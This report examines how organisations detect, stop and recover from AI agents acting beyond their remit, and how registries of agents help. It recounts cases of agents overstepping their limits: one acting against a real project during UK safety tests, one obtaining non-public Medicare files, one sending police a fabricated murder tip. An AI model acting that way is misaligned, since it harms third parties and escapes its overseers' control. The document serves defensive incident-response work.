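Suppose she puts the chance of harm at 30%, because companies often send files to outside storage for good reasons. A harmful export would cost $20,000 an hour, finding the owner would take six hours, and a mistaken stop would cost $30,000 in late invoices and staff time.

- Waiting: 0.3 × $20,000 × 6 = $36,000
- Stopping: 0.7 × $30,000 = $21,000

She should stop the export even though she thinks it is probably harmless. By the formula, stopping is the better choice whenever p exceeds c ÷ (c + h × t), which is 20% here, so she only has to judge whether the chance of harm is above or below one in five. At p = 0.3, waiting would be better only if she could find the owner in less than three and a half hours, so a reliable record of owners could change the decision.

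The formula depends on several assumptions:

- harm builds up at a steady rate until somebody finds the owner;
- the owner knows whether the activity is harmful and can end it at once;
- a stop works immediately and completely;
- stopping a harmful agent has no cost of its own;
- the company cares only about the average cost.

The fourth assumption is wrong for the service account. Disabling it would delay the invoices whether or not the export was harmful, and so would cost the full $30,000. That is still less than $36,000, but a stop is now justified only if the chance of harm exceeds 25%.

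A narrower stop can be better even if it might fail. Suppose blocking the storage address has an 80% chance of preventing the harm and would cost $3,000 if the export turned out to be legitimate. The expected cost is then $7,200 from harm the block fails to prevent (0.3 × 0.2 × $120,000) plus $2,100 from blocking a legitimate export (0.7 × $3,000). The total of $9,300 is less than half the cost of disabling the account.

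A short automatic pause would further reduce the harm from mistakes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends "circuit-breakers" for accidental incidents, which trigger automatically and are quick to reset, like a halt in stock-market trading. The paper is about catastrophes, but a company could apply the same idea to a database by suspending any login for fifteen minutes if it sends an unusual number of records outside the company. A legitimate export would finish a little late, and the responder would have time to investigate.

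### Irreversible harm and essential services

Irreversible harm often doesn't build up steadily. If the agent copied the whole database in the first hour, stopping it at 04:00 would save nothing, whatever the result of the formula. The responder therefore has to consider what the agent could do next as well as the rate of harm so far.

Suppose there is only a 5% chance that the activity is harmful. With the original figures, waiting would cost $6,000 on average and stopping $28,500, so she should wait. But if a harmful agent would delete the company's only backup before anyone found the owner, at a cost of $2 million, waiting would cost $100,000 on average and she should stop. If the loss could bankrupt the company, she has more reason to stop than these averages show, because the company would not survive to benefit from the times when waiting turned out well.

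In a safety-critical service, stopping an agent by mistake may be more dangerous than wrongly leaving it running. If an agent assigns ambulances to emergency calls, stopping it could kill people within minutes, even if it is making harmful decisions, unless human dispatchers are ready to take over. The harm from a stop is then no longer a fixed sum, and it isn't reasonable to trade it against money. The people who run the service should arrange the handover before stopping the agent, if the harm the agent is doing allows time for it.

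The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". As Perez points out, legal instruments rarely specify what counts as a safe state or who may order the stop. In a process plant, operators may have to shut down equipment in a set sequence because an abrupt halt can be dangerous. Similarly, stopping the ambulance agent is safe only if somebody else is answering the calls.

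A company can also make an agent less autonomous without switching it off. Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence* reports that NIST's draft profile recommends defining in advance when to do this during a response. The ambulance agent could keep suggesting assignments while a dispatcher approves each one. This only helps if the dispatcher has time to check the suggestions and the agent can't act through another login.

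### The UK institute's one-hour response

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity, and it found that the agent had acted against a real software project. AISI declared an incident, ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day, it disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

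The one-hour containment time is counted from the alert, but the agents had begun acting outside their task on 25 July, about three days before they were contained. The most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. AISI acknowledges that general monitoring caught the activity afterwards, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. The National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief similarly said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact would not be enough.

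AISI still responded quickly, but it had advantages that the responder at 02:00 lacks. It ran the agents on its own machines and controlled access to the models. It needed outside help only with what the agents had left on GitHub, which AISI and GitHub removed together. Most of these details come from AISI, which said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

AISI also stopped far more than the runs in which it later found problems. Of the 122 runs in the evaluation, 112 showed no action outside the task. But stopping a research test does little harm compared with letting an agent continue to target real people, so a broad stop was the right choice while the scope was unknown.

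Other organisations can't always tolerate one. Japan AISI, the Japanese counterpart of the UK institute, warns in its AI incident guidance that failing to grasp the scope of impact could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". A responder who doesn't know what an agent has affected has to stop more systems to be safe, which increases c in the formula. A large c is a reason to hesitate, so poor knowledge of scope can make a stop too broad or too late.

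A lack of precise controls had the same result in June 2026, although no agent had misbehaved. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Perez's study also suggests that often nobody stops an AI system that is causing harm. Two language models coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that the study retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of economic or informational harm mostly lacked somebody with the legal authority. These results don't settle whether companies should be more willing to stop agents, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out most mistaken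 shutdowns of harmless systems.

### Switching an agent back on

Containment doesn't remove the cause. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders lift the restrictions before they have dealt with the threat, they will be back where they started. In the 02:00 case, unblocking the storage address in the morning would let the export resume if the agent was still running.

The October guidance devotes one of its ten practices to recovery. Before restarting an agent, the operator should:

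1. rebuild the model, its program and its tools from versions that it has verified;
2. fix or report any weakness that the agent exploited;
3. confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work;
4. check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them;
5. write down the decision and the risk that remains.

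For incidents during training, the guidance also says that recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make it harder to detect next time. A company that only uses the agent can't do much about this, but it can replay the recorded sequence of actions to test its own monitors. The TechRadar article recommends doing this even if the vendor says it has fixed the model. A successful replay only shows that the monitors would catch the same actions, and an agent may act differently next time.

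AISI took much longer to restart its evaluations than to stop them. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reassessed how it designed them. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Anthropic trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the government's order, then restored access to its two models in stages, finishing on 1 July.

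The law helps little with such decisions. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system may resume.

In *Beyond Zero*, an employee can lift some restrictions by passing another check, while the security team lifts others, perhaps after interviewing the employee and her manager. The analyst's agent would be a difficult case because the company never approved it and has no verified version to rebuild from. If the sales staff still want their summaries, it would be safer to retire the agent and build a new one with its own login, an owner, and no permission to send files outside the company.

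## Whether and why unregistered agents take longer to contain

In the invented 02:00 case, the company took six hours to stop an unregistered agent. The case illustrates how a missing record might delay a response, but not how often that happens. Surveys and real incidents only partly support the link between missing records and slower containment. In the public cases with known dates, most of the delay came before the operator had noticed anything, so nobody was looking for an owner yet.

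### Where the time goes

A response has six steps, and a missing record affects some more than others. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each step works, because nobody seems to have measured these effects.

| Step | What it depends on | Likely effect of a missing record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Monitoring of data, payments and systems | Small, unless the monitors need to know what the agent normally does |
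| See that an agent is causing it | Logs that tell one program from another | Large, because responders start with the programs they know about |
| Find somebody with authority | A policy, or a named owner | Large if only the owner may order a stop |
| Learn the agent's reach | A list of its credentials, and logs | Moderate, because responders have to find the credentials themselves |
| Stop it | Access to a login, a network path or a machine | Small once somebody has authority |
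| Tell those affected | Knowing whom the agent affected and how to contact them | Small |

Time to containment covers the first five steps. Telling the people affected can start before containment or finish long after it. Time to disclosure ends with public notice.

Several of the steps can overlap. After the 02:00 alert, the responder can phone the scripts' owners while one colleague lists the systems the service account can access and another copies the logs. The company can also warn the file-storage firm before knowing what kind of program is sending the files. Staff can do all of this without knowing who owns the agent. An unknown owner prevents them from stopping it only if company policy requires the owner's approval, or if nobody else can access the login, the network or the machine.

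Let d be the time to notice the harm, i the time to see that an agent is causing it, a the time to find somebody with authority, r the time to learn the agent's reach and s the time to stop it. If the search for its reach runs alongside the search for its owner, and the company waits for both, the time to containment is

T = d + max(i + a, r) + s.

In the example, d and s are close to zero, while i and a each took three hours. Suppose the responder's colleagues took four hours to work out the agent's reach. Then T = max(3 + 3, 4) = 6 hours. If the colleagues had finished in one hour, the total would still have been six hours. If the responder had found the department head an hour sooner, it would have been five.

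If company policy had let her block the storage address herself, i, a and r would all have dropped out. How much a missing owner delays containment therefore depends on the company's policy, even when the agent is the same.

### The argument for a link

The case for worrying about unregistered agents has three premises:

1. Unregistered agents are common.
2. When an agent has no record, particular steps in the response take longer.
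3. Those steps make up enough of the total delay to matter.

The second and third premises together imply that unregistered agents take longer to contain. The first determines how many organisations should care, and is the only one with much published data.

### How common unregistered agents are

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published a survey with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells tools for managing agents' identities and access, commissioned it. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% said they had strong visibility into their agents. Respondents most often found the unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms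 (47%).

The headline of Salivio's article overstates the survey data. An organisation that found an unknown agent last winter and registered it may have none today. One that has never looked would count among the other 18%, even if it has dozens. The survey also doesn't measure what share of agents are unknown, because a company with one unlisted agent among 500 would give the same answer as a company with 50 among 60.

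Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the discoveries as agents or workflows that security or IT did not previously know about. Some of them were probably not unregistered agents in the strict sense, because a workflow may be ordinary automation, and the team that built it may have kept a good record of it.

WitnessAI, which sells software for monitoring and governing AI, paid The Harris Poll to survey 300 senior executives in the United States (100 C-level executives and 200 vice presidents) between 11 May and 1 June 2026. According to WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), 70% said their organisations were using or piloting agents. Of those, 18% said all their agents were formally inventoried and approved by security.

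The remaining 82% matches the Cloud Security Alliance's figure by coincidence. It measures something else, since it includes companies that have a complete list of agents but whose security team hasn't approved every one. The answers may also depend on the respondent's seniority. Among C-level executives, 68% had full confidence in their visibility into the AI that accesses company data, compared with 46% of vice presidents. Vice presidents are usually closer to the work, so their answers are probably more accurate.

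IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports on a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells software for observing computer systems. Nine in ten thought they could root out rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and the answers are predictions about the leaders' own performance. A registered agent can also go rogue as easily as an unregistered one. Still, the answers suggest that IT leaders expect establishing what an agent did to be harder than removing it.

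All three companies that paid for these surveys sell products that the results make more attractive. Even so, the first premise is probably true in a modest form, in that many organisations that use agents have had at least one their security team didn't know about. This is unsurprising, since staff can create agents in ordinary office software. The surveys are much weaker evidence of how many such agents there are or how much harm they cause. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year, but neither account of the survey gives the share of incidents that involved an agent nobody knew about.

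### Which steps a missing record slows

The Cloud Security Alliance's article also supports the second premise, arguing that unknown agents complicate incident response, but it offers no measurements.

The 02:00 case shows why the effect of a missing record would be hard to measure. The responder spent 70 minutes ruling out scripts, and the shared login contributed at least as much to that delay as the missing record did. A record could have spared her the 110 minutes of tracing. The last three hours had several causes: the agent had no record, its builder had left and the policy didn't let the responder act alone. A study that attributed all six hours to the missing record would overstate its effect.

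A missing record could speed up a response. If the finance team had registered an agent that pays suppliers, the team would probably ask the responder to wait until the day's payments had gone out. With an unclaimed agent, there is no owner to ask for a delay, and some companies may disable any agent that isn't on the register. The advantage is smaller when the agent uses a shared login.

IBM's annual study of data breaches comes closest to measuring the effect. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a breach, and IBM publishes the results. The study uses "shadow AI" for AI tools that staff use without the organisation's approval. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives these average times in days:

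| Breaches | To identify | To contain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving shadow AI | 185 | 62 | 247 |
| All breaches | 181 | 60 | 241 |

The difference is six days, and four of them come before the organisation has identified the breach. The comparison slightly understates the gap, because the average for all breaches includes those with shadow AI. If shadow AI was involved in 20% of breaches, as the report states, the average for the rest was about

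(241 − 0.2 × 247) ÷ 0.8 = 239.5 days.

The gap is therefore 7.5 days, or about 3%. This is approximate because another 11% of organisations weren't sure whether shadow AI was involved.

A gap of 3% would be weak evidence even in a good sample, and the Ponemon Institute's sample is not statistical, so the gap has no margin of error. Companies where staff use unapproved AI may also have poorer security in other ways. Shadow AI is also mostly different from unregistered agents, because it includes employees pasting customer records into a chatbot. A chatbot used this way needs no service account and may not keep running after the employee goes home.

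In the 2025 report, organisations' own security teams found 57% of the breaches involving shadow AI, compared with 50% of breaches overall. This is also some evidence against the idea that unapproved AI is harder to notice.

The 2026 edition of IBM's report covers 602 organisations whose breaches occurred between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% of the sample and that their average cost rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. IBM draws a new sample each year, so these increases don't show that the same companies got worse.

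The 2026 edition of IBM's report seems to add little on containment times. ComplexDiscovery's detailed account, the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) and IBM's own summary, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), give no separate time for unapproved AI. The average for all breaches rose to 247 days, which SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) divides into 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. The 2025 total for shadow AI was coincidentally also 247 days, so the new average could easily be mistaken for a new result about unapproved tools.

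None of these figures, from IBM or from the three surveys, compares registered agents with unregistered ones.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending left its intended bounds and obtained non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government agency Services Australia runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. In Australian Eastern Standard Time, the main events were:

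- 19 June, around 4 to 5 am: The agent accessed the portal. It was still 18 June in the United States.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review that covered billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September, 2:42 am: OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address that receives security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2:12 pm: Services Australia's security staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
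- 15 September: They confirmed that the portal had a weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline at 6 pm.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it.

About 83 days passed between the access and OpenAI's notice. Press reports usually give 84 because they count from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done and another 29 to tell Services Australia, which then took five and a half days to read the email, check it and close the portal. The government made the incident public on 24 September.

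Nobody appears to have spent any of this time looking for the agent's owner. OpenAI ran the agent itself and had kept enough information to identify one run among billions almost two months later. For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

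The next 29 days of delay were due to slow notification. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That is right, because Services Australia needed only the portal's name and a short description of the problem to close the portal.

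The incident's classification probably caused some delay as well, but only after containment. Services Australia closed the portal on the same day that it rated the incident "low", but the rating may help explain why the prime minister's office heard nothing for another four days. The rating was reasonable on technical grounds, since OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, but it didn't reflect how much ministers would want to know about the first incident of its kind in Australia.

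The 83 days are also a bad measure of how long the agent did harm. OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence of ongoing access. If that is correct, the agent may have stopped accessing the portal the same morning, which would make the time to containment a few hours and the time to disclosure 97 days. The weakness stayed open until 15 September, which created a separate risk that someone else could use it.

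If Services Australia had noticed the access in June, its staff would have had no record in which to look up the agent and might have needed days to trace it to OpenAI. They could still have taken the portal offline at once. Hugging Face's staff similarly stopped OpenAI's agents on 13 July, a week before anyone knew the agents were connected with OpenAI.

### The false tip and Google's May incidents

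On 18 July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 went beyond its intended limits and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages during an automated test. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October.

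Again, the search for an owner doesn't explain the delay. Detection took 72 of the 81 days and notification took the other nine. Anthropic was running the test, and the police say Anthropic ended the process after finding the tip, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). A record of the agent's purpose might not have made detection quicker. Anthropic says the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms, so a monitor that compared the agent's actions with those instructions could have let the tip through.

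The police department's website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. This prevented most of the harm the tip could have done, but it also meant nobody at the department had a reason to ask who had sent it, since a spam filter treats a false tip from an AI agent like any other.

Google took roughly four months to confirm Gemini's May break-ins, a delay that is harder to interpret because TechRadar doesn't divide it into detection, investigation and notification. Missing records could have caused some of the delay, but so could weak monitoring or a slow legal review, and there is no basis for choosing between them.

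| Case | Before the operator noticed | From then until it told the victim | Time spent looking for the agent's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | None reported |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | None reported |
| Google's May incidents | Not known | Not known; about four months until Google confirmed them | Not known |

Infosecurity Magazine contrasts the Medicare case with the UK AI Security Institute's, where staff contained the agents within an hour of an alert. It concludes that organisations need monitoring that quickly alerts them to an agent's activity. The two cases with known dates support this view, because in each the operator could identify its own agent as soon as it looked. The delay therefore depended on when the operator looked and how soon it then told the victim.

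This counts against the third premise only up to a point, because the operators in these cases are not typical. A large AI developer usually keeps transcripts of its training and evaluation runs, so it can search them afterwards. An ordinary company may have no transcripts and no idea which department built the agent, and its incidents are rarely reported in newspapers. The public cases therefore show that long delays can happen even when the operator has good records, but they are weak evidence of how long containment takes when the operator has none.

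How much a missing owner matters also depends on how quickly a company notices harm. If finding somebody with authority takes six hours, that search accounts for less than 0.5% of the delay when the company needs 54 days to notice the harm, but nearly 99% when it notices in five minutes. As a company improves its monitoring, missing records therefore cause a growing share of the remaining delay, even if the records haven't got any worse.

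### Seventy days to disclosure

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026, it contained 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

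That figure is close to the 72 days in Philadelphia and not far from the 83 days in Australia. But the ledger measures time to disclosure, so it doesn't show that agents typically go uncontained for more than two months. A company can contain an agent in an hour and then spend ten weeks investigating, consulting lawyers and contacting victims. It can also disclose an incident before it has finished containing it.

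The 70-day median might at most give a loose upper limit on containment time. If every company in the ledger had stopped its agent before speaking publicly, at least half of the agents would have stopped within 70 days. That limit is as consistent with a typical containment time of 20 minutes as with one of two months, so it doesn't help decide whether missing records matter.

The ledger also leaves out incidents that no one reported. Some companies find an unregistered agent, switch it off within the hour and tell nobody, while others haven't noticed their agent yet. Leaving out the quick cases raises the median time, and leaving out the undetected ones lowers it, so it is hard to know whether the median is too high or too low.

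The ledger often lacks the detail to explain the delay, even for the incidents it includes. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was too long, but that a reasonable delay depends on the type of incident and how long the company needs to fix its weaknesses. His second point is a reason not to treat the median as a measure of negligence, because a company may be withholding the details of a weakness until it has fixed it. That doesn't justify withholding them from the organisation the agent affected.

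### Separating missing records from everything else

If a researcher studied a hundred incidents and found that companies contained registered agents in two hours on average and unregistered ones in eight, registration might still not be the reason for the difference. A company that registers its agents probably also watches them more closely, gives each one its own login and has somebody on call at night. Any of these could shorten a response even if nobody opened the register.

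The way companies discover unregistered agents could also distort the result. If a company learns that an agent is unregistered only when a long incident prompts an investigation, slow incidents will be over-represented among those known to involve unregistered agents. A quick incident may end when somebody disables a login, without anyone checking whether the agent was registered.

A fair comparison of registered and unregistered agents would use incidents from the same company, or from companies with similar monitoring. For each incident, the researcher would need to know whether the agent had a registry record before the harm began, whether that record was still accurate, whether the agent shared a login, and who had the power to stop it. She should measure containment time from both the first harmful action and the first alert, because only the second measurement excludes the time before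 anyone was alerted.

Most of this information is easy to collect. A responder could write down when the alert arrived, when she realised an agent was responsible, when she reached somebody with authority and when the harm stopped. The company in the example could get these times from its call logs and server records, and after a few incidents it would know whether its delays came from missing owners or from something else.

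## Agent inventories and registration: what is recorded and enforced

An inventory lists the agents that a company has found running, which can include agents that nobody asked permission to run. Registration controls which agents may start by requiring that an owner and a purpose be recorded before an agent gets credentials.

An inventory without registration soon goes out of date. In the 02:00 case, a search for agents on Monday would have missed the analyst's agent if she had started it on Tuesday. A search also shows what an agent is doing but not what the company agreed to, so responders can't use it to determine whether an export is legitimate. Registration alone covers only the agents whose builders ask to register them. It misses agents that were already running when the process began and new ones that use an existing login.

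Comparing the two lists is more useful than reading either alone. If an agent is in the inventory but not the register, the company has to find it an owner or switch it off. If it is in the register but not the inventory, it may have stopped, and somebody should then revoke its credentials. It may also be running somewhere the search doesn't cover, which would help in planning the next search.

Companies already keep lists of their technology, but these tend not to record agents as agents. David Baum, who runs a company that sells AI governance software, gives three reasons in TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*. Equipment lists contain servers, but an agent may be a scheduled function inside somebody else's web service. Software lists contain applications, but one application may include three, five or ten AI features that each act as a separate agent. Login systems contain users,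 so an agent that uses an employee's permissions 200 times an hour appears as the employee.

In the 02:00 case, the company had records of both the server and the service account, but no entry connected them to each other or to an agent.

### What the record should contain

The example entries below show what the company might have had on file if it had registered the analyst's agent and kept the record current.

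| Responder's question | Field | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can I call, and who else if nobody answers? | Owner and deputy | The department head and the sales manager, with night-time numbers for both |
| Is the agent supposed to be doing this? | Purpose | Weekly summaries of customer accounts; no transfers outside the company |
| Which logins do I close? | Credentials | Its own read-only database login; one key for the model |
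| Where was it allowed to go? | Permitted systems | Customer database; the sales team's shared folder |
| Who else has logs, and who could refuse its calls? | Model and vendor account | The model's name and version; the department's account number |
| Could another agent restart it? | Parent agent | None |
| How do I find out what it did? | Log location | The cloud team's log store, which keeps entries for 90 days |
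| How do I stop it, and what else will stop? | Stop procedure | Disable the database login; only the summaries stop |
| Can I trust this record? | Review or expiry date | Owner confirmed it in June; login expires in December |

The credentials field should list the names of logins and keys but never the secrets themselves. Otherwise anyone who could read the register, including a misbehaving agent, could use those credentials.

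An agent's permitted systems are the ones the company approved, which may be far fewer than its login can access. The shared service account, for example, could access 12 systems. A register can copy the actual permissions from the login system and show them beside the approved ones, so that someone notices the difference before an incident. Even then, the register won't show everything the agent can access, because it doesn't record passwords left in settings files.

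Saul also recommends recording which business function each credential supports, what its normal behaviour looks like, and a revocation procedure that the company has tested. A note of normal behaviour would have been useful at 02:00, since an agent that writes weekly summaries has no obvious reason to copy files at night. He also tells companies to check that they keep logs for at least as long as they take, on average, to detect an incident. Keeping them longer would be safer, because many incidents take longer than average to detect.

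### Finding the agents that already run

Agents leave traces in several places, but each place reveals only some of the agents. Suppose the company starts looking for other agents in the week after the export.

An agent inventory can begin with consent grants, which the login system already lists. The list shows each outside application an employee has connected, who clicked "Allow" and what data the application may read or change. Staff can sort the list by amount of access and date of last use, then ask the employees what the applications do. The list doesn't distinguish an agent from a calendar tool, and an application that had no AI features when the employee approved it may have gained an agent since. It also leaves out agents that log in with a password or a key, so the analyst's agent would not be on it.

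Service accounts take more work to check. The company may first have to compile a list of them because, according to Saul, the service accounts, keys and tokens that AI systems create never appear in the inventories that incident responders use. For each account, the administrator writes down the programs that should be using it, and a colleague uses the logs to list the machines that have used it. The analyst's agent would appear as a machine that none of the script owners recognised. This check fails when two programs share both a machine and an account. It also misses agents that act under an employee's own login, although opening hundreds of records an hour all night would be unusual for an employee.

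Calls to model vendors show up in bills and network logs. The analyst's old department pays for her agent's calls, so someone in finance could have found the agent by asking what the invoice was for. A bill shows which account paid but not which program made the calls. If the company buys model calls through its cloud provider, the charge can be hard to spot because it is one line in a much larger invoice. Network logs show which machine made a call, but they also include every employee's chatbot use. Neither source reveals an agent that runs on a supplier's systems or uses a model on the company's own machines.

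The company can also search its code repositories for libraries that call models, files that configure an agent's tools, and scheduled jobs. This can reveal an agent before anyone runs it. The code may include the agent's instructions, which help a responder judge what its author intended. It usually also shows who wrote it, which helps with what Baum calls developer side projects, agents that do real work until their builder changes jobs and forgets to turn them off. However, many results will be abandoned experiments, and the running version may differ from the stored one. The search also misses agents that staff build in point-and-click office tools, because there is no code to find, and the analyst may never have uploaded her code.

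For purchased software, the company has to go through each package's settings and release notes and ask the supplier which features act on their own. Baum says many of these agents are on by default, and that some platforms show what the agents do only to customers who upgrade. These findings may be out of date after the next update. A subscription that an employee bought on expenses won't be on the list of suppliers.

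The same agent may turn up in several searches, so the company has to merge the results by machine, key or person. The analyst's agent would appear once as an unexplained machine and once as an unexplained bill. From those two entries, the company would learn which server was involved and which department head had the authority to stop the agent. Finding this out took six hours on the night of the incident.

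### Estimating how many agents the search missed

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many agents both searches missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the check of service accounts finds 20 agents and the check of bills finds 30, with 12 agents on both lists. The company has then found 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 different agents. The bills revealed 12 of the 20 agents that were using service accounts, or 60%. If they revealed the same share of all agents, the total would be

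30 ÷ 0.6 = 50,

and 12 agents would still be missing.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes an agent no more likely to appear on the other. This is doubtful, because official projects tend to have both an account and a budget, while improvised agents may have neither. The lists would then overlap more than by chance, making the estimate too low. An agent that borrows an employee's login and uses a free model could never appear on either list. The company should therefore expect more than 12 missing agents. It could repeat the calculation with a source that finds different kinds of agent, such as consent grants.

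### From request to retirement

Registration follows an agent for as long as it runs:

1. Request: the builder fills in the fields in the table and names an owner who has agreed to take the agent on.
2. Approval: somebody other than the builder compares the purpose with the access requested. Baum suggests rating both how risky the agent's intended behaviour is and how much damage its access would allow. The analyst's agent would score low on behaviour and high on access, because it only writes summaries but can read every customer record.
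3. Issue: the login system creates a separate credential for the agent, limited to the permitted systems and tagged with the number of the record.
4. Change: the owner updates the record before the agent gets a new tool, login or model. Without this step, a responder could be reading about an agent that no longer exists in that form.
5. Review: on the review date, or sooner if the owner leaves, somebody confirms that the company still needs the agent and that the record is correct. If nobody replies, the company suspends the credential for a few days before revoking it, so that anyone who depends on the agent has time to complain.
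6. Retirement: the owner saves the logs, closes every credential, stops the program and removes any scheduled restarts. The company keeps the record, because the agent's actions may come to light long after it has stopped.

The review step matters most for an agent like the analyst's. When she resigned, the personnel system could have notified whoever runs the register, and the company would have had to choose a new owner or retire the agent.

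### No credential without a record

Registration is enforced only if the systems that issue credentials deny them to any agent without a record. The builder supplies the record's number, and the login system checks that somebody has approved the record, that it hasn't expired and that its owner still works at the company. If any check fails, the agent gets no login, and a login that has already been issued expires when the record lapses.

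If a policy only asked staff to fill in a form, the analyst could have forgotten to do so, and her agent would have worked just as well. Under the credential rule, the builder finds out about a missing record as soon as the agent can't open the database, so the company doesn't have to rely on people's memories or threaten anyone.

But the rule alone would not have stopped her, because her agent used an existing service account and nobody had to issue it a new login. To stop her, the company would also have had to give each program its own login and accept that login only from the machine that runs the program.

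Credentials that expire quickly would help too. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe just-in-time provisioning, in which a system grants access when a task needs it and withdraws it automatically when the task ends. If the system checks the register each time, a copied credential is useful only briefly, and an agent whose record has lapsed is refused access for its next task. But a fault in the register could stop every agent in the company at once, so essential services would need another way to get access.

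Some agents do not need a credential from the company. An employee can buy a model key with her own card, or let an agent act under her own login. A company can apply the rule to consent grants by requiring an administrator to approve each new application. It can also withhold access from a new software package until there is a record, but an agent that arrives in an update may inherit access the company granted earlier. The rule has no effect on an agent that another organisation runs, or on one that needs no login because it only reads and posts on public websites.

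Revoking every unregistered credential on the same day would stop agents that already do necessary work, such as invoicing. A company could instead set a deadline for each group of systems, starting with those that hold customer data, and move each program to its own login before closing the shared one. Saul's advice to begin with a single AI system and complete its record makes sense, because a full record for one important agent is more useful in an incident than a hundred entries with only a name.

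### How Microsoft's registry treats unknown agents

Microsoft Agent 365 is a commercial service for managing AI agents, built around a registry. Microsoft announced it in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and released it to business customers on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month (Microsoft, 2026). According to Microsoft, the registry covers agents that have an identity in its login system, agents that the customer registers, and "shadow agents", which run without the IT department's knowledge. Several of the features were still previews when Microsoft described them.

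According to *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026), each agent's record can include its name, description, publisher, platform, owner, permissions, recent activity, and the data and tools it can use. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention a deputy or a written stop procedure. Administrators can use the registry to block or delete agents, which partly makes up for the missing procedure, but a responder still wouldn't know what else will stop. A footnote says the details vary with the platform an agent came from and how it was built and registered, so some entries may contain much less than others.

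An administrator reviews each new agent's capabilities, permissions and data access, then publishes or rejects the agent. The dashboard also flags agents without an owner, and a rule can reassign some of them automatically. Reassignment keeps the owner field filled, but a new owner who has never heard of the agent would be little help during an incident.

Microsoft manages large numbers of agents with "agent identity blueprints", templates that set the permissions and policies for a class of agents. An administrator approves a blueprint once, every agent made from it inherits the settings, and disabling the blueprint shuts them all down. This could work well for short-lived sub-agents, which nobody could register by hand, but disabling a blueprint to stop one agent would also stop all the others that share it.

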